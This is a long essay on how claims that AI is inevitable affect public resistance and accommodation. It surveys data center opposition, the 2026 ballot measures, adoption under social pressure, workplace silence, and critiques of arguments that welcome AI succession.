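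O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed that included four doom headlines and four ordinary climate headlines. Beforehand, about half the participants watched a short video on how headlines manipulate emotions, and the others watched one about drawing. The drawing group rated the doom headlines 4.4 out of 7 for manipulativeness and the ordinary ones 3.3. For each extra point of manipulativeness participants saw in the doom headlines, their intention to act for the environment was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. O'Boyle and colleagues take this as a reason for campaigners to reconsider doom messages.

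Their data don't show that doom discourages action, though. Everyone saw the doom headlines, and caring little about the climate probably makes people find them more manipulative. The researchers did assign the video on manipulation at random, which allows a partial check. The video raised the doom headlines' manipulativeness rating by 0.94 points. If seeing manipulation had caused the weaker intentions, the video should have lowered intentions by about 0.12 points. Instead, they were 0.04 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. The video may have encouraged people in some other way that offset the harm, but the simpler explanation is that seeing manipulation did little to weaken intentions.

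The evidence on hope is equally modest. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 results on hope and climate engagement. Messages designed to raise hope increased engagement by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, which means that about 53 percent of the people who received one would be more engaged than the typical person who didn't. The kind of hope seems to matter far more. People who were hopeful about being able to act were considerably more engaged (a correlation of 0.40), while people who were hopeful because they thought climate change wasn't a problem were less engaged by the same amount. These are correlations, and taking part in campaigns may itself make people hopeful. But they are a reason to be wary of reassuring people that AI is harmless.

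### Applying the results to AI

Most claims that AI is inevitable lack the features that produced rationalization in these experiments. Laurin and colleagues found rationalization when a government had already decided on a ban. AGI, by contrast, is a forecast, and forecasters disagree publicly about whether anyone can slow its development. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American laboratories called for a slower pace, which gave anyone following the news reason to doubt that the pace was beyond human control. Laurin and colleagues speculated that a similar doubt arose during the Arab uprisings of 2011, when citizens who saw neighboring regimes fall stopped treating their own as permanent.

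The source of the forecast also matters. Kay and colleagues attributed theirs to pollsters and scholars with an excellent record and nothing to sell. People who hear from an AI seller that AI is unstoppable have an obvious reason to discount the claim, and may feel that the seller is pressuring them. A seller they see as legitimate might still provoke reactance. In the experiment in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, people reacted about as strongly to legitimate restrictions as to illegitimate ones, although their physical arousal came later when the restriction was legitimate.

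These conditions favor reactance where AI threatens something people personally value. A resident who learns that the council will probably approve a data center next month is much like a frequent driver who learns that officials will probably vote for a lower speed limit. For a distant forecast of AGI, the closest comparison may be the Americans who read about a ban in India on phoning while driving and didn't respond either way. Rationalization is most likely after an employer has installed an AI system and made it compulsory, when the change is in force and an employee could lose her job for refusing it.

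This is an inference from a few small studies, but it fits the surveys in which Americans' dislike of AI grew as chatbots spread. It doesn't mean that calling AI inevitable helps the opposition. In Little Rock, people turned to violence when they thought they could win, whereas hearing that AI is inevitable might make someone angrier about it while convincing her that she has no chance. Reactance would keep the discouraged campaigner in the futility example going only if it raised the value she places on the law from $1,000 to more than $1,250. None of these experiments measured both how much people wanted to prevent an outcome and whether they thought they could.

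## What people have done: opposition and adoption

Americans who oppose AI have had more success at zoning hearings than in Congress. Companies train and run AI models in data centers, huge buildings full of computers that need land, electricity, water and usually permission to build. Residents have become good at stopping companies from getting that permission. Yet more Americans are using AI, including many who expect it to harm them. The local opposition might suggest that claims of inevitability don't discourage people, and the growing use might suggest that they do, but both trends have other plausible explanations.

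### How local opponents win

A developer typically asks a town to rezone land, a utility to supply power, and a county or state to grant tax breaks. Opponents only have to block one of these. NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) describes a group of women in Loudoun County, Virginia, who live near a gas-powered data center and regularly attend public hearings. It also reports that officials often sign nondisclosure agreements with developers, which makes residents more suspicious. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed four council members who had approved a $6 billion data center a week earlier, according to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*.

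Port Washington, Wisconsin, a town of roughly 12,000 people, appears to have held the country's first referendum against data centers on April 7, 2026 (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*). Residents, unhappy about a data center campus there, voted to put new hurdles in the way of such development (Krawczyk, 2026, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*).

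Companies sometimes drop projects under pressure. Researchers at Caltech attribute Amazon's withdrawal from Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona, to local concern about how much water the cooling system would use. But the developer kept trying to build the project outside the city limits.

State governments have also moved to restrict data centers. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on the largest ones, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project at a closed mill (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*). By the summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that governments increasingly impose such restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. Governor Hochul, who imposed New York's moratorium, had earlier negotiated the state's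 AI safety law down to a weaker version that does not let the state ban dangerous models.

Most estimates of how many projects opponents have disrupted come from Data Center Watch, a research project of an AI security company. The first-quarter figures are from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

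| Period | Projects blocked or delayed by local opposition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter. That number may not be comparable with the others, since canceling a project is more drastic than delaying it. Raw Story reports 20 cancellations in the first quarter, a record at the time but far fewer than the 75 projects blocked or delayed. Adding the quarters together would also be a mistake, because a project that stalls in March may still be stalled in June. None of these figures measures how much computing power AI companies have lost, since a developer who fails in one county can apply in another.

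### The votes of November 3

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states on November 3, 2026 (quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026)). Voters took the side of limiting data centers in 40 of them. In the exception, Harwood, North Dakota, they rejected a review requirement for certain developments. The measures varied a lot in strength, as the breakdown by Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, shows:

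| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centers entirely | 5 |
| Banned them with exceptions, or banned only large ones | 12 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Added zoning rules, a voter approval requirement or financial conditions | 5 |
| Refused rezoning, permission to build, or terms for negotiating with a developer | 6 |
| Expressed opposition, or declined to express support, in a non-binding vote | 9 |
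| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood) | 1 |

About half of the 41 measures imposed a ban or a moratorium. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) overstates the results when it says that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. It also reports that 77 percent of voters opposed data center development. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages there, and all ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

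The results are lopsided, but the towns weren't a random sample. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which need someone to write a petition and collect signatures. A town where everyone thought resistance was hopeless would have held no vote, so it wouldn't be counted. The results show that many people haven't given up, but we can't use them to estimate how many have.

The votes also fit the futility model better than they might seem to. By Edlin and colleagues' arithmetic, a single vote has about a 1 in 600 chance of deciding a close election with 5,000 voters, 200 times the chance with a million. Someone who thinks she has no influence over AGI can still reasonably think she has some influence over what happens to the field at the end of her road.

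The usual argument for inevitability also has little force in a local fight. "If we don't do it, somebody else will" may discourage a senator who is considering a national pause, but a resident who worries about noise from a data center could take it as a reason to vote no, since the company would then build somewhere else. So the ballot results are less informative than they appear about whether inevitability claims weaken resistance to AI as a whole.

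### AI, or the electricity bill?

How much these fights reflect resistance to AI also depends on what the opponents object to. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 US adults, 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community. Of these, 72 percent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. But the pollsters offered only those three reasons, so nobody could choose AI itself.

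In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, opponents of local data centers answered in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic. Only 14 percent expressed general negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults, and the most common words among opponents were "water," "resources" and "environment."

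The Virginia researchers also asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, although 22 percent would accept only payments above $1 million. A $10,000 rebate should not win over someone who opposes a data center because she fears that AI will end humanity. The payment was hypothetical, so people may not have meant the number they gave, but most treated the data center as a nuisance that money could make up for.

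Opposition to data centers can also grow even when views of AI barely change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent between a survey that ended in March and one in June and July. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent. Heavy AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than non-users, but almost as many of them opposed local data centers (60 percent, compared with 64 percent of non-users).

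Activists' own accounts mostly support this. Kasey Hatch, who lives near the gas-powered data center in Loudoun County, uses AI in her job at a bank and has built an online dashboard to track the center's noise. Juli Briskman, a county supervisor there, told NPR that she has opposed data centers since 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. *The Accidental Activists of Data Center Alley* (Quart, 2026) reports that others in Northern Virginia joined mostly to protect their homes and exclusive private communities. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers.

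Still, dislike of AI seems to contribute to this opposition. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, attitudes to data centers were closely tied to views of AI, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that only 8 percent of the opponents knew of a data center near their home. The other 92 percent can't have been reacting to noise they hear themselves, although a distant data center can raise their electricity bills, and they may fear that the next one will be closer. Opposition is stronger where developers are more likely to build. Texas Politics Project's *Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* describes a poll in which 62 percent of rural Texans opposed data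 centers in their communities, compared with 45 percent of city dwellers.

### An experiment with four buildings

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute tested whether people object to data centers as they would to any large, unpleasant facility near their home. Researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to read about a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill, and asked them to imagine it within 10 miles of their home (Cole, 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*). People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and preferred the nuclear plant to the data center. They also rated data center developers as the most willing to break promises and hurt the community.

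The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people who judge a data center are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large." Maura Austin, one of the researchers, thinks people are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, 2026).

The experiment doesn't establish this. Besides its link to AI, a data center uses more power than a warehouse and creates fewer permanent jobs. The results suggest that the jobs matter. A third of the people who read about a warehouse spontaneously mentioned jobs, always favorably, compared with 15 percent of those who read about a data center, some of whom were skeptical. Data centers scored lowest on expected benefits to the town and higher on benefits to the country, so an ordinary "not in my backyard" attitude could explain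 much of the opposition. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers could describe the same building to everyone, but tell half that it would train AI models and half that it would store photographs and stream films.

Opinion may also have changed quickly. In November 2025, a Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans found them divided over data centers but not overwhelmingly hostile. Its designer, Stephen Ansolabehere, concluded that respondents judged them much like other big industrial projects (Salata Institute's *On Data Centers, Local Vibes Matter More Than Electricity Prices*). Both he and the Virginia researchers could have been right at the time.

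### Do opponents think AI itself is unstoppable?

Some people may fight data centers because they have given up on stopping AI and want to fight the part they can affect. Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First nearly says this, arguing that the debate over the speed of AI development is abstract apart from data centers, which puts their developers at the center of it. His firm's survey appears in *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors building. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution similarly told NPR that people "feel like they no longer have control over the technology." These interpretations are plausible and come from people who study public opinion, but the opponents quoted in these reports mostly talk about noise, bills and land.

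A poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors stricter AI rules, is better evidence. Of 1,007 likely voters, 57 percent would keep out a local data center that came with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent would do so if AI safety guardrails were attached (AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026)). The first version of the offer encouraged people to refuse, so the real effect is probably smaller. Still, guardrails don't reduce local nuisances such as noise, so the voters who changed their minds seem to have cared about AI and believed that rules could make it safer. That belief is hard to reconcile with thinking AI is beyond control.

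Some organizers openly reject the claim. An appeal in Food & Water Action's *The People Have Spoken* (2026) begins, "Big Tech wants you to think their massive AI data center buildout is inevitable." The group, which campaigns on water and energy, evidently expects its supporters to find the claim insulting rather than discouraging. That expectation is consistent with reactance, but the appeal isn't evidence of how readers respond.

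None of these pollsters asked opponents whether they think anyone can stop AI. If people who think AI can't be stopped are taking out their frustration on data centers, they should be at least as active in local campaigns as equally worried people who think it can. If fatalism generally discourages people, those who think AI can't be stopped should be less active. Adding that question to the Virginia or Annenberg surveys, plus one about attending a hearing or signing a petition, would help separate these possibilities.

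Opposition to data centers grew while executives were calling AI inevitable, but the timing doesn't show whether those claims affected it. Over the same period, developers were proposing more data centers, people were worrying about their electricity bills, and an election was approaching. News of one town's victory may also have encouraged the next or, in Granovetter's terms, brought more people past their thresholds. Data Center Watch found that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and that communities had learned from one another's methods. Inevitability claims could have slowed this growth, sped it up by annoying people, or had no effect. To tell which, one would need to estimate how much opposition would have grown without them, for example by comparing similar towns where residents heard different messages.

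### Pauses, strikes and refusals

Other campaigns target AI more directly, but are smaller or ask for less. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed. Signing takes almost no effort, so even people who see little chance of success may do it. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that lasted about 30 days, and other protesters went without food outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Under the futility model, people who accept such hardship must see some chance of success or feel a strong duty to act.

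Workers with a union have more practical leverage. American video game performers struck for nearly eleven months from July 2024, largely over AI. Their contract requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of her, and lets her suspend that consent during a strike. The performers didn't try to keep AI out of games. People can believe that AI is here to stay and still strike over who controls it, so a union that bargains over terms hasn't necessarily stopped resisting.

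In Britain, more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in February 2025 to protest a government plan that would have let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. In March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Newspapers and celebrities had also campaigned against the plan, so the musicians were not solely responsible for the government's change of position.

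In June 2025, academics in the Netherlands published an open letter asking universities to keep AI out of their software and to ban it for student assignments. They challenged the idea that universities must adapt to whatever companies release. Many American instructors have refused AI more quietly by going back to handwritten exams. Some may be committed opponents of AI, while others may use it heavily themselves and want to know what their students have learned.

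These examples show that people will make sacrifices to resist AI, especially where they have a contract to negotiate or a government to lobby. But these are the campaigns that made the news, and nobody has counted the workers who considered a strike over AI and decided it was pointless.

### Using AI while distrusting it

Meanwhile, Americans have been using AI more. Quinnipiac asked about several uses in both April 2025 and March 2026:

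| Have used AI tools for | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researching topics they are curious about | 37% | 51% |
| Analyzing data | 17% | 27% |
| Creating images | 16% | 24% |
| School or work projects | 24% | 27% |
| Nothing (never used AI) | 33% | 27% |

In the later survey, 76 percent of Americans thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. About 73 percent had used AI, so at least 49 percent must have both used it and distrusted it this much. By the same arithmetic, at least 28 percent had used AI and expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

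Distrust of AI's answers was high in both years and hardly changed as use grew, but expectations of harm increased. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking." It may not be much of a contradiction, because people can sensibly consult a source that is right most of the time if they check what matters, just as they read restaurant reviews without believing all of them.

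Employers' demands probably explain only a little of the increase. Use for school or work projects rose by three points, a change that could easily be chance in polls of this size, while use to satisfy curiosity rose by fourteen. One in five respondents had asked AI for medical advice and 15 percent for personal advice, and employers rarely require either. Some of the growth in data analysis may have come from use at work. Employees may also use their company's AI system without seeing it as their own choice. Quinnipiac did not ask why people used AI.

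Usefulness is a simpler explanation for most of it. The tools improved a lot over that year, and many are free. In Annenberg's survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29 percent of those who used it many times or almost every day. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, party, education and other characteristics. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like it may use it more. Either way, most heavy users don't need to feel resigned in order to use it.

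Resignation is more plausible among heavy users who expect AI to harm the country, about 10 percent of adults (29 percent of the 34 percent who are heavy users). But they may use AI because it's convenient, as many people who worry about the climate still fly. Heavy users also opposed data centers almost as often as non-users did, so using AI doesn't seem to make people much less willing to oppose them.

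Researchers could detect resignation by asking people whether they would prefer that nobody had the technology. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues did something similar with social media in 2023. American college students who used TikTok wanted about $59 on average to give it up for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it, but they were willing to pay $28 to have everyone at their university leave it, themselves included. They used TikTok partly because others did. A student who keeps using a chatbot because her classmates would otherwise get ahead may also prefer that nobody had it. If so, rising use would partly reflect how hard it is to refuse alone.

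## Whether people already accommodate the AI they expect to win

Accommodation means adjusting to an expected winner, and people could do this in at least three ways. A student may use a chatbot because her classmates do. A publisher may settle with an AI company because it expects the company to dominate the market. Someone who thinks AI will take over may side with it against other people. Experiments show that people want AI partly because others have it. Some people also hide their doubts about it at work, though they seem more afraid of their employers than of any future AI. There is almost no sign of people siding with AI systems because they expect them to win, apart from a few writers who welcome AI replacing humanity.

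### Using AI because others do

Sellers often tell people to join in before it is too late. The newsletter writer emilykbest describes a SXSW London panel where the founder of an app named TWINNING predicted that AI would generate 99 percent of all content within three years and concluded that people might as well have perfect digital replicas of actors. emilykbest thinks such predictions quiet opposition, but offers no data on this.

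Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, measured the pressure to keep up in dollars. They asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 then received either the subscription or cash, depending on the answer, which gave parents a reason to answer honestly. On average, parents would pay $1.83 more for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. They would pay about $11 more if 80 percent of other teenagers used AI than if 20 percent did, an increase of more than 60 percent.

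About half the parents also read about an experiment in which high school students with access to AI later scored nearly 20 percent lower in quantitative reasoning without it. These parents went from expecting AI to improve such skills to expecting it to erode them. They would still pay as much for the subscription as the other parents, but 57 percent of them would have preferred that no student use AI, compared with 44 percent of the others.

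Many parents will evidently buy their own child something they wish no child had, much like the students who would have paid to get everyone off TikTok. When the researchers asked parents why they let their teenager use AI despite wanting a ban, about 20 percent said the child would otherwise fall behind, which was the most common kind of answer.

The parents don't seem to have been rationalizing. In a follow-up experiment, they were about as likely to want a ban when they imagined 80 percent of teenagers using AI as when they imagined 20 percent. A company that looked only at its sales might think parents had come to approve of its product.

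The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Parents saw all four scenarios on one screen, which may have encouraged them to write a higher number in each box. Schoolwork is also unusually competitive, so the result may not apply to uses such as asking a chatbot for recipes, where people who refuse don't fall behind others.

Social pressure can also discourage people from using AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American remote workers to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on AI, and their work got worse as a result. In a July 2025 survey reported in Ipsos' *Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, 29 percent of workers did not discuss their use of AI with colleagues. Other people hide their objections to AI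 rather than their use of it.

### Hidden doubts at work

In Kuran's account of preference falsification, opponents keep quiet because they expect to be on the unpopular side. Several commercial surveys suggest that some workers do this with AI. In a survey of 1,009 workers at small American companies, published in January 2026 by Business.com and Dialog, 30 percent said they acted more optimistic about AI around colleagues than they felt, according to Decided's *Your team's AI feedback is not reliable yet*.

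Other surveys measure how many workers pretend to use or know AI, which is a slightly different matter. BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are* reports that 16 percent of more than 1,000 full-time American professionals surveyed sometimes pretended to use AI. WalkMe, a software company, found that the share of workers who admitted pretending to know AI in a meeting fell from 45 percent in 2025 to 28 percent in 2026, according to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026). Workers who exaggerate their skills may still like AI, and the decline suggests that such pretense fades once people learn to use the tools.

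Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a Movchan Agency survey of people who work on AI, in which 82 percent had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent feared losing equity. But 72 percent said they would support a pause on AI capabilities. If these numbers are roughly right, many people in the industry privately want a pause but are afraid to argue for one at work.

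I would not lean on the 82 percent, though.

The question covered worries about accuracy as well as safety, so an engineer who kept quiet about a chatbot's wrong answers counts the same as one who kept quiet about fears of a catastrophe. Commercial surveys also tend to be designed to attract headlines. The reasons people gave for keeping quiet concern the power their employers already have over their careers, which would silence them whether or not they thought AI was inevitable.

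In *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong*, Lovich, Meier and Taylor (2025) found that 76 percent of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31 percent of individual contributors were. Workers may be feigning enthusiasm, or executives may not be asking them how they feel.

People might also misjudge what others think. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* compared actual and perceived opinion in 11 countries. In seven of them, people underestimated how many others thought climate change was mainly human-caused, with the largest gap, 12 percentage points, in Brazil. In the other four, people overestimated that share, including by 17 points in China. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study about AI, and the climate results are too mixed to justify assuming that AI's opponents underestimate how many people agree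 with them.

### Yielding to the companies

In one US survey, about four in ten people reportedly expected large technology companies to gain the most power from AI, and nearly one in five expected the AI systems themselves to. So about twice as many people have a reason to accommodate the companies as have a reason to accommodate the AI. But people who expect a company to become powerful may want to restrain it while they still can, and the polls on regulation and the votes on data centers suggest that this reaction is more common.

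Businesses have been more accommodating. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023. News Corp signed a larger deal with OpenAI in May 2024, which could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to its Wall Street Journal. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, but in May 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon for use in AI. A publisher that thinks AI companies will win anyway may prefer money now to years in court. It may also sign because the price is good, and by charging for its articles it insists that the companies have no right to take them for free.

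### Politeness and the robot uprising

The most quoted evidence that people are preparing for AI to take power is a survey about politeness to AI. The publisher Future surveyed 510 Americans and 518 Britons in December 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported that 12 percent of respondents were polite to AI in case of a robot uprising. But Government Technology's *How many people are polite to AI* reported the figure as 12 percent of the American AI users who were polite. About half the Americans used AI and 67 percent of those were polite, so by that account only roughly 20 people gave this reason, and some of them were presumably joking.

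Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* found that 39 percent of 2,000 Americans thought past behavior toward AI would one day "be taken into account somehow." The wording doesn't specify by whom, so a respondent might have had in mind a vengeful machine or a company that keeps chat logs. People may also be polite for a much more ordinary reason. In the Ipsos survey, 36 percent of British adults thought politeness made a helpful answer more likely.

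The joke has a serious version. In 2010, a user of the forum LessWrong named Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help create it. Anyone who believed this would have a selfish reason to help the AI win. The usual objection is that punishing people once the AI exists can't change what they did, so the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. A different AI might also punish people for helping its rival. The idea, known as Roko's basilisk, is famous, but few people seem to have acted on it.

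People sometimes take an AI system's side for reasons other than pleasing a future ruler. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, publicized his conversations with it and lost his job. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested until the company brought it back for subscribers. Lemoine thought he was protecting someone vulnerable, and the users missed a companion.

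### Would people hand over authority?

In some polls, many people say they are willing to give AI political power. A survey published in 2021 by IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI that had access to voters' data. Among Europeans, 51 percent supported the idea, as did 75 percent of Chinese respondents, while 60 percent of Americans opposed it. The survey predates ChatGPT, and its results probably reflect people's opinion of politicians more than their expectations of AI. A British businessman who ran for Parliament in 2024 with "AI Steve," an AI avatar that was supposed to help set his policies, got 179 votes.

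Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement. He presented it as a way to stop corruption, which is an argument that AI would do the job better, not that it will inevitably take the job.

Arguments about performance seem to persuade people. Research described by the D^3 Institute at Harvard found that the public supported automating 30 percent of occupations, but 58 percent when the researchers described AI as clearly outperforming human workers. So a forecast that AI will become very capable could reduce resistance even among people who think they are free to refuse it.

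But more than 73 percent of the 2,122 US adults in a Johns Hopkins University survey wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?*. Daily users and people who viewed AI positively also wanted regulation.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, cite a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which 71 percent of Americans thought sentient AIs deserved respectful treatment, but 85 percent thought AIs should remain subservient to humans. In their own study, 589 US adults rated the acceptability of 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each person rated only 12, so about 70 people judged each one. Thanking an AI assistant was the most acceptable, but participants also accepted shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks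 to continue existing. This suggests that people who thank a chatbot are not necessarily deferring to it.

### Writers who welcome succession

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is perhaps the most eminent scientist to call human succession by AI both inevitable and welcome. In a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession," he urged people to prepare for it instead of resisting it. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he gave a four-part argument:

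1. No single authority runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that either AI or humans augmented by AI would take over. The difference matters a lot, since many people who dread the first outcome might not mind the second. His first premise extends the familiar argument that nobody can coordinate to an unlimited period. His last premise is doubtful among humans, since brilliant scientists often work for less brilliant politicians, but it is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

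None of this shows that succession would be good. To argue that it would be, Sutton relies on the idea that AIs would be humanity's offspring and that people can choose to be proud of them. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same comparison decades earlier, calling such machines "mind children" and recommending that humans eventually bow out. According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Google's co-founder Larry Page also argued that digital life is a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The comparison with children is appealing, but most parents don't expect their children to displace them while they are still alive.

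The philosopher Derek Shiller made a case for replacement in 2017 that doesn't depend on inevitability. He argued that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, they should let those beings have the planet's resources, even if humans went extinct as a result. Someone who accepts this has a reason to help AI replace us even if that would be easy to prevent. But the argument requires the new beings to be conscious, because otherwise nobody would enjoy the better lives. It also gives little weight to the wishes of the people who would be replaced.

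The prediction adds nothing to the moral case for succession. Everyone will die eventually, but that doesn't excuse murder. Karl Popper criticized this kind of reasoning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) as "moral futurism," the view that whoever is going to win is in the right. Anyone who wants to help succession along because it is certain also faces a practical difficulty. Their help makes no difference if succession will happen at the same time and in the same way whatever people do, and if their help would bring it sooner, opposition could delay it.

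George Orwell thought that admiring power also makes people worse at predicting who will have it. In a 1946 essay, he noted that the political writer James Burnham had predicted a German victory while Germany was winning the war. "Whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible," Orwell wrote. This criticism doesn't obviously fit Sutton, who has held his views about AI for a long time. It may fit people who became sure that AI would win after a year of impressive new models.

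### Have thresholds fallen?

If people were becoming more willing to accommodate AI, their thresholds would fall, meaning they would switch when fewer others had. No study appears to have measured this. The experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues comes closest, because it recorded what the same parents would do at four levels of use by others. The first row of the table gives rough averages based on their results. The second shows what would happen if a message that AI is inevitable lowered every parent's threshold by 20 percentage points.

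| Share of other teenagers using AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the average parent would pay | $18 | $22 | $25 | $29 |
| The same, with thresholds 20 points lower | $22 | $25 | $29 | $33 |

At a price of $25, the average parent in the first row buys once 60 percent of other teenagers use AI, while the average parent in the second row buys once 40 percent do. A researcher could look for this difference by telling half the parents that AI is unstoppable.

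But a forecast can also increase sales without lowering anyone's threshold. A parent who thought 40 percent of teenagers used AI might raise her offer from $22 to $29 after hearing that 80 percent soon will. She is as reluctant as before but now expects more teenagers to use it. So rising chatbot use is poor evidence that people have become more willing to give in.

The warning about quantitative reasoning is a partial test of the opposite effect, whether an argument can raise thresholds for adopting AI. If the warning had raised them, parents who read it would have offered less at each level of use. They didn't, so these thresholds may be hard to shift with arguments about AI's merits. We don't know whether arguments about its inevitability would shift them more.

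The point at which people would side with AI against other people is even harder to study, because no AI system can yet reward its supporters. The surveys suggest that few people would do so now, but opinions given before a defeat can fail to predict behavior after it. In a French poll in the summer of 1939, 76 percent favored using force if Germany tried to seize Danzig. A year later, after Germany had conquered France, most French officials stayed in their posts under a government that collaborated with the occupiers.
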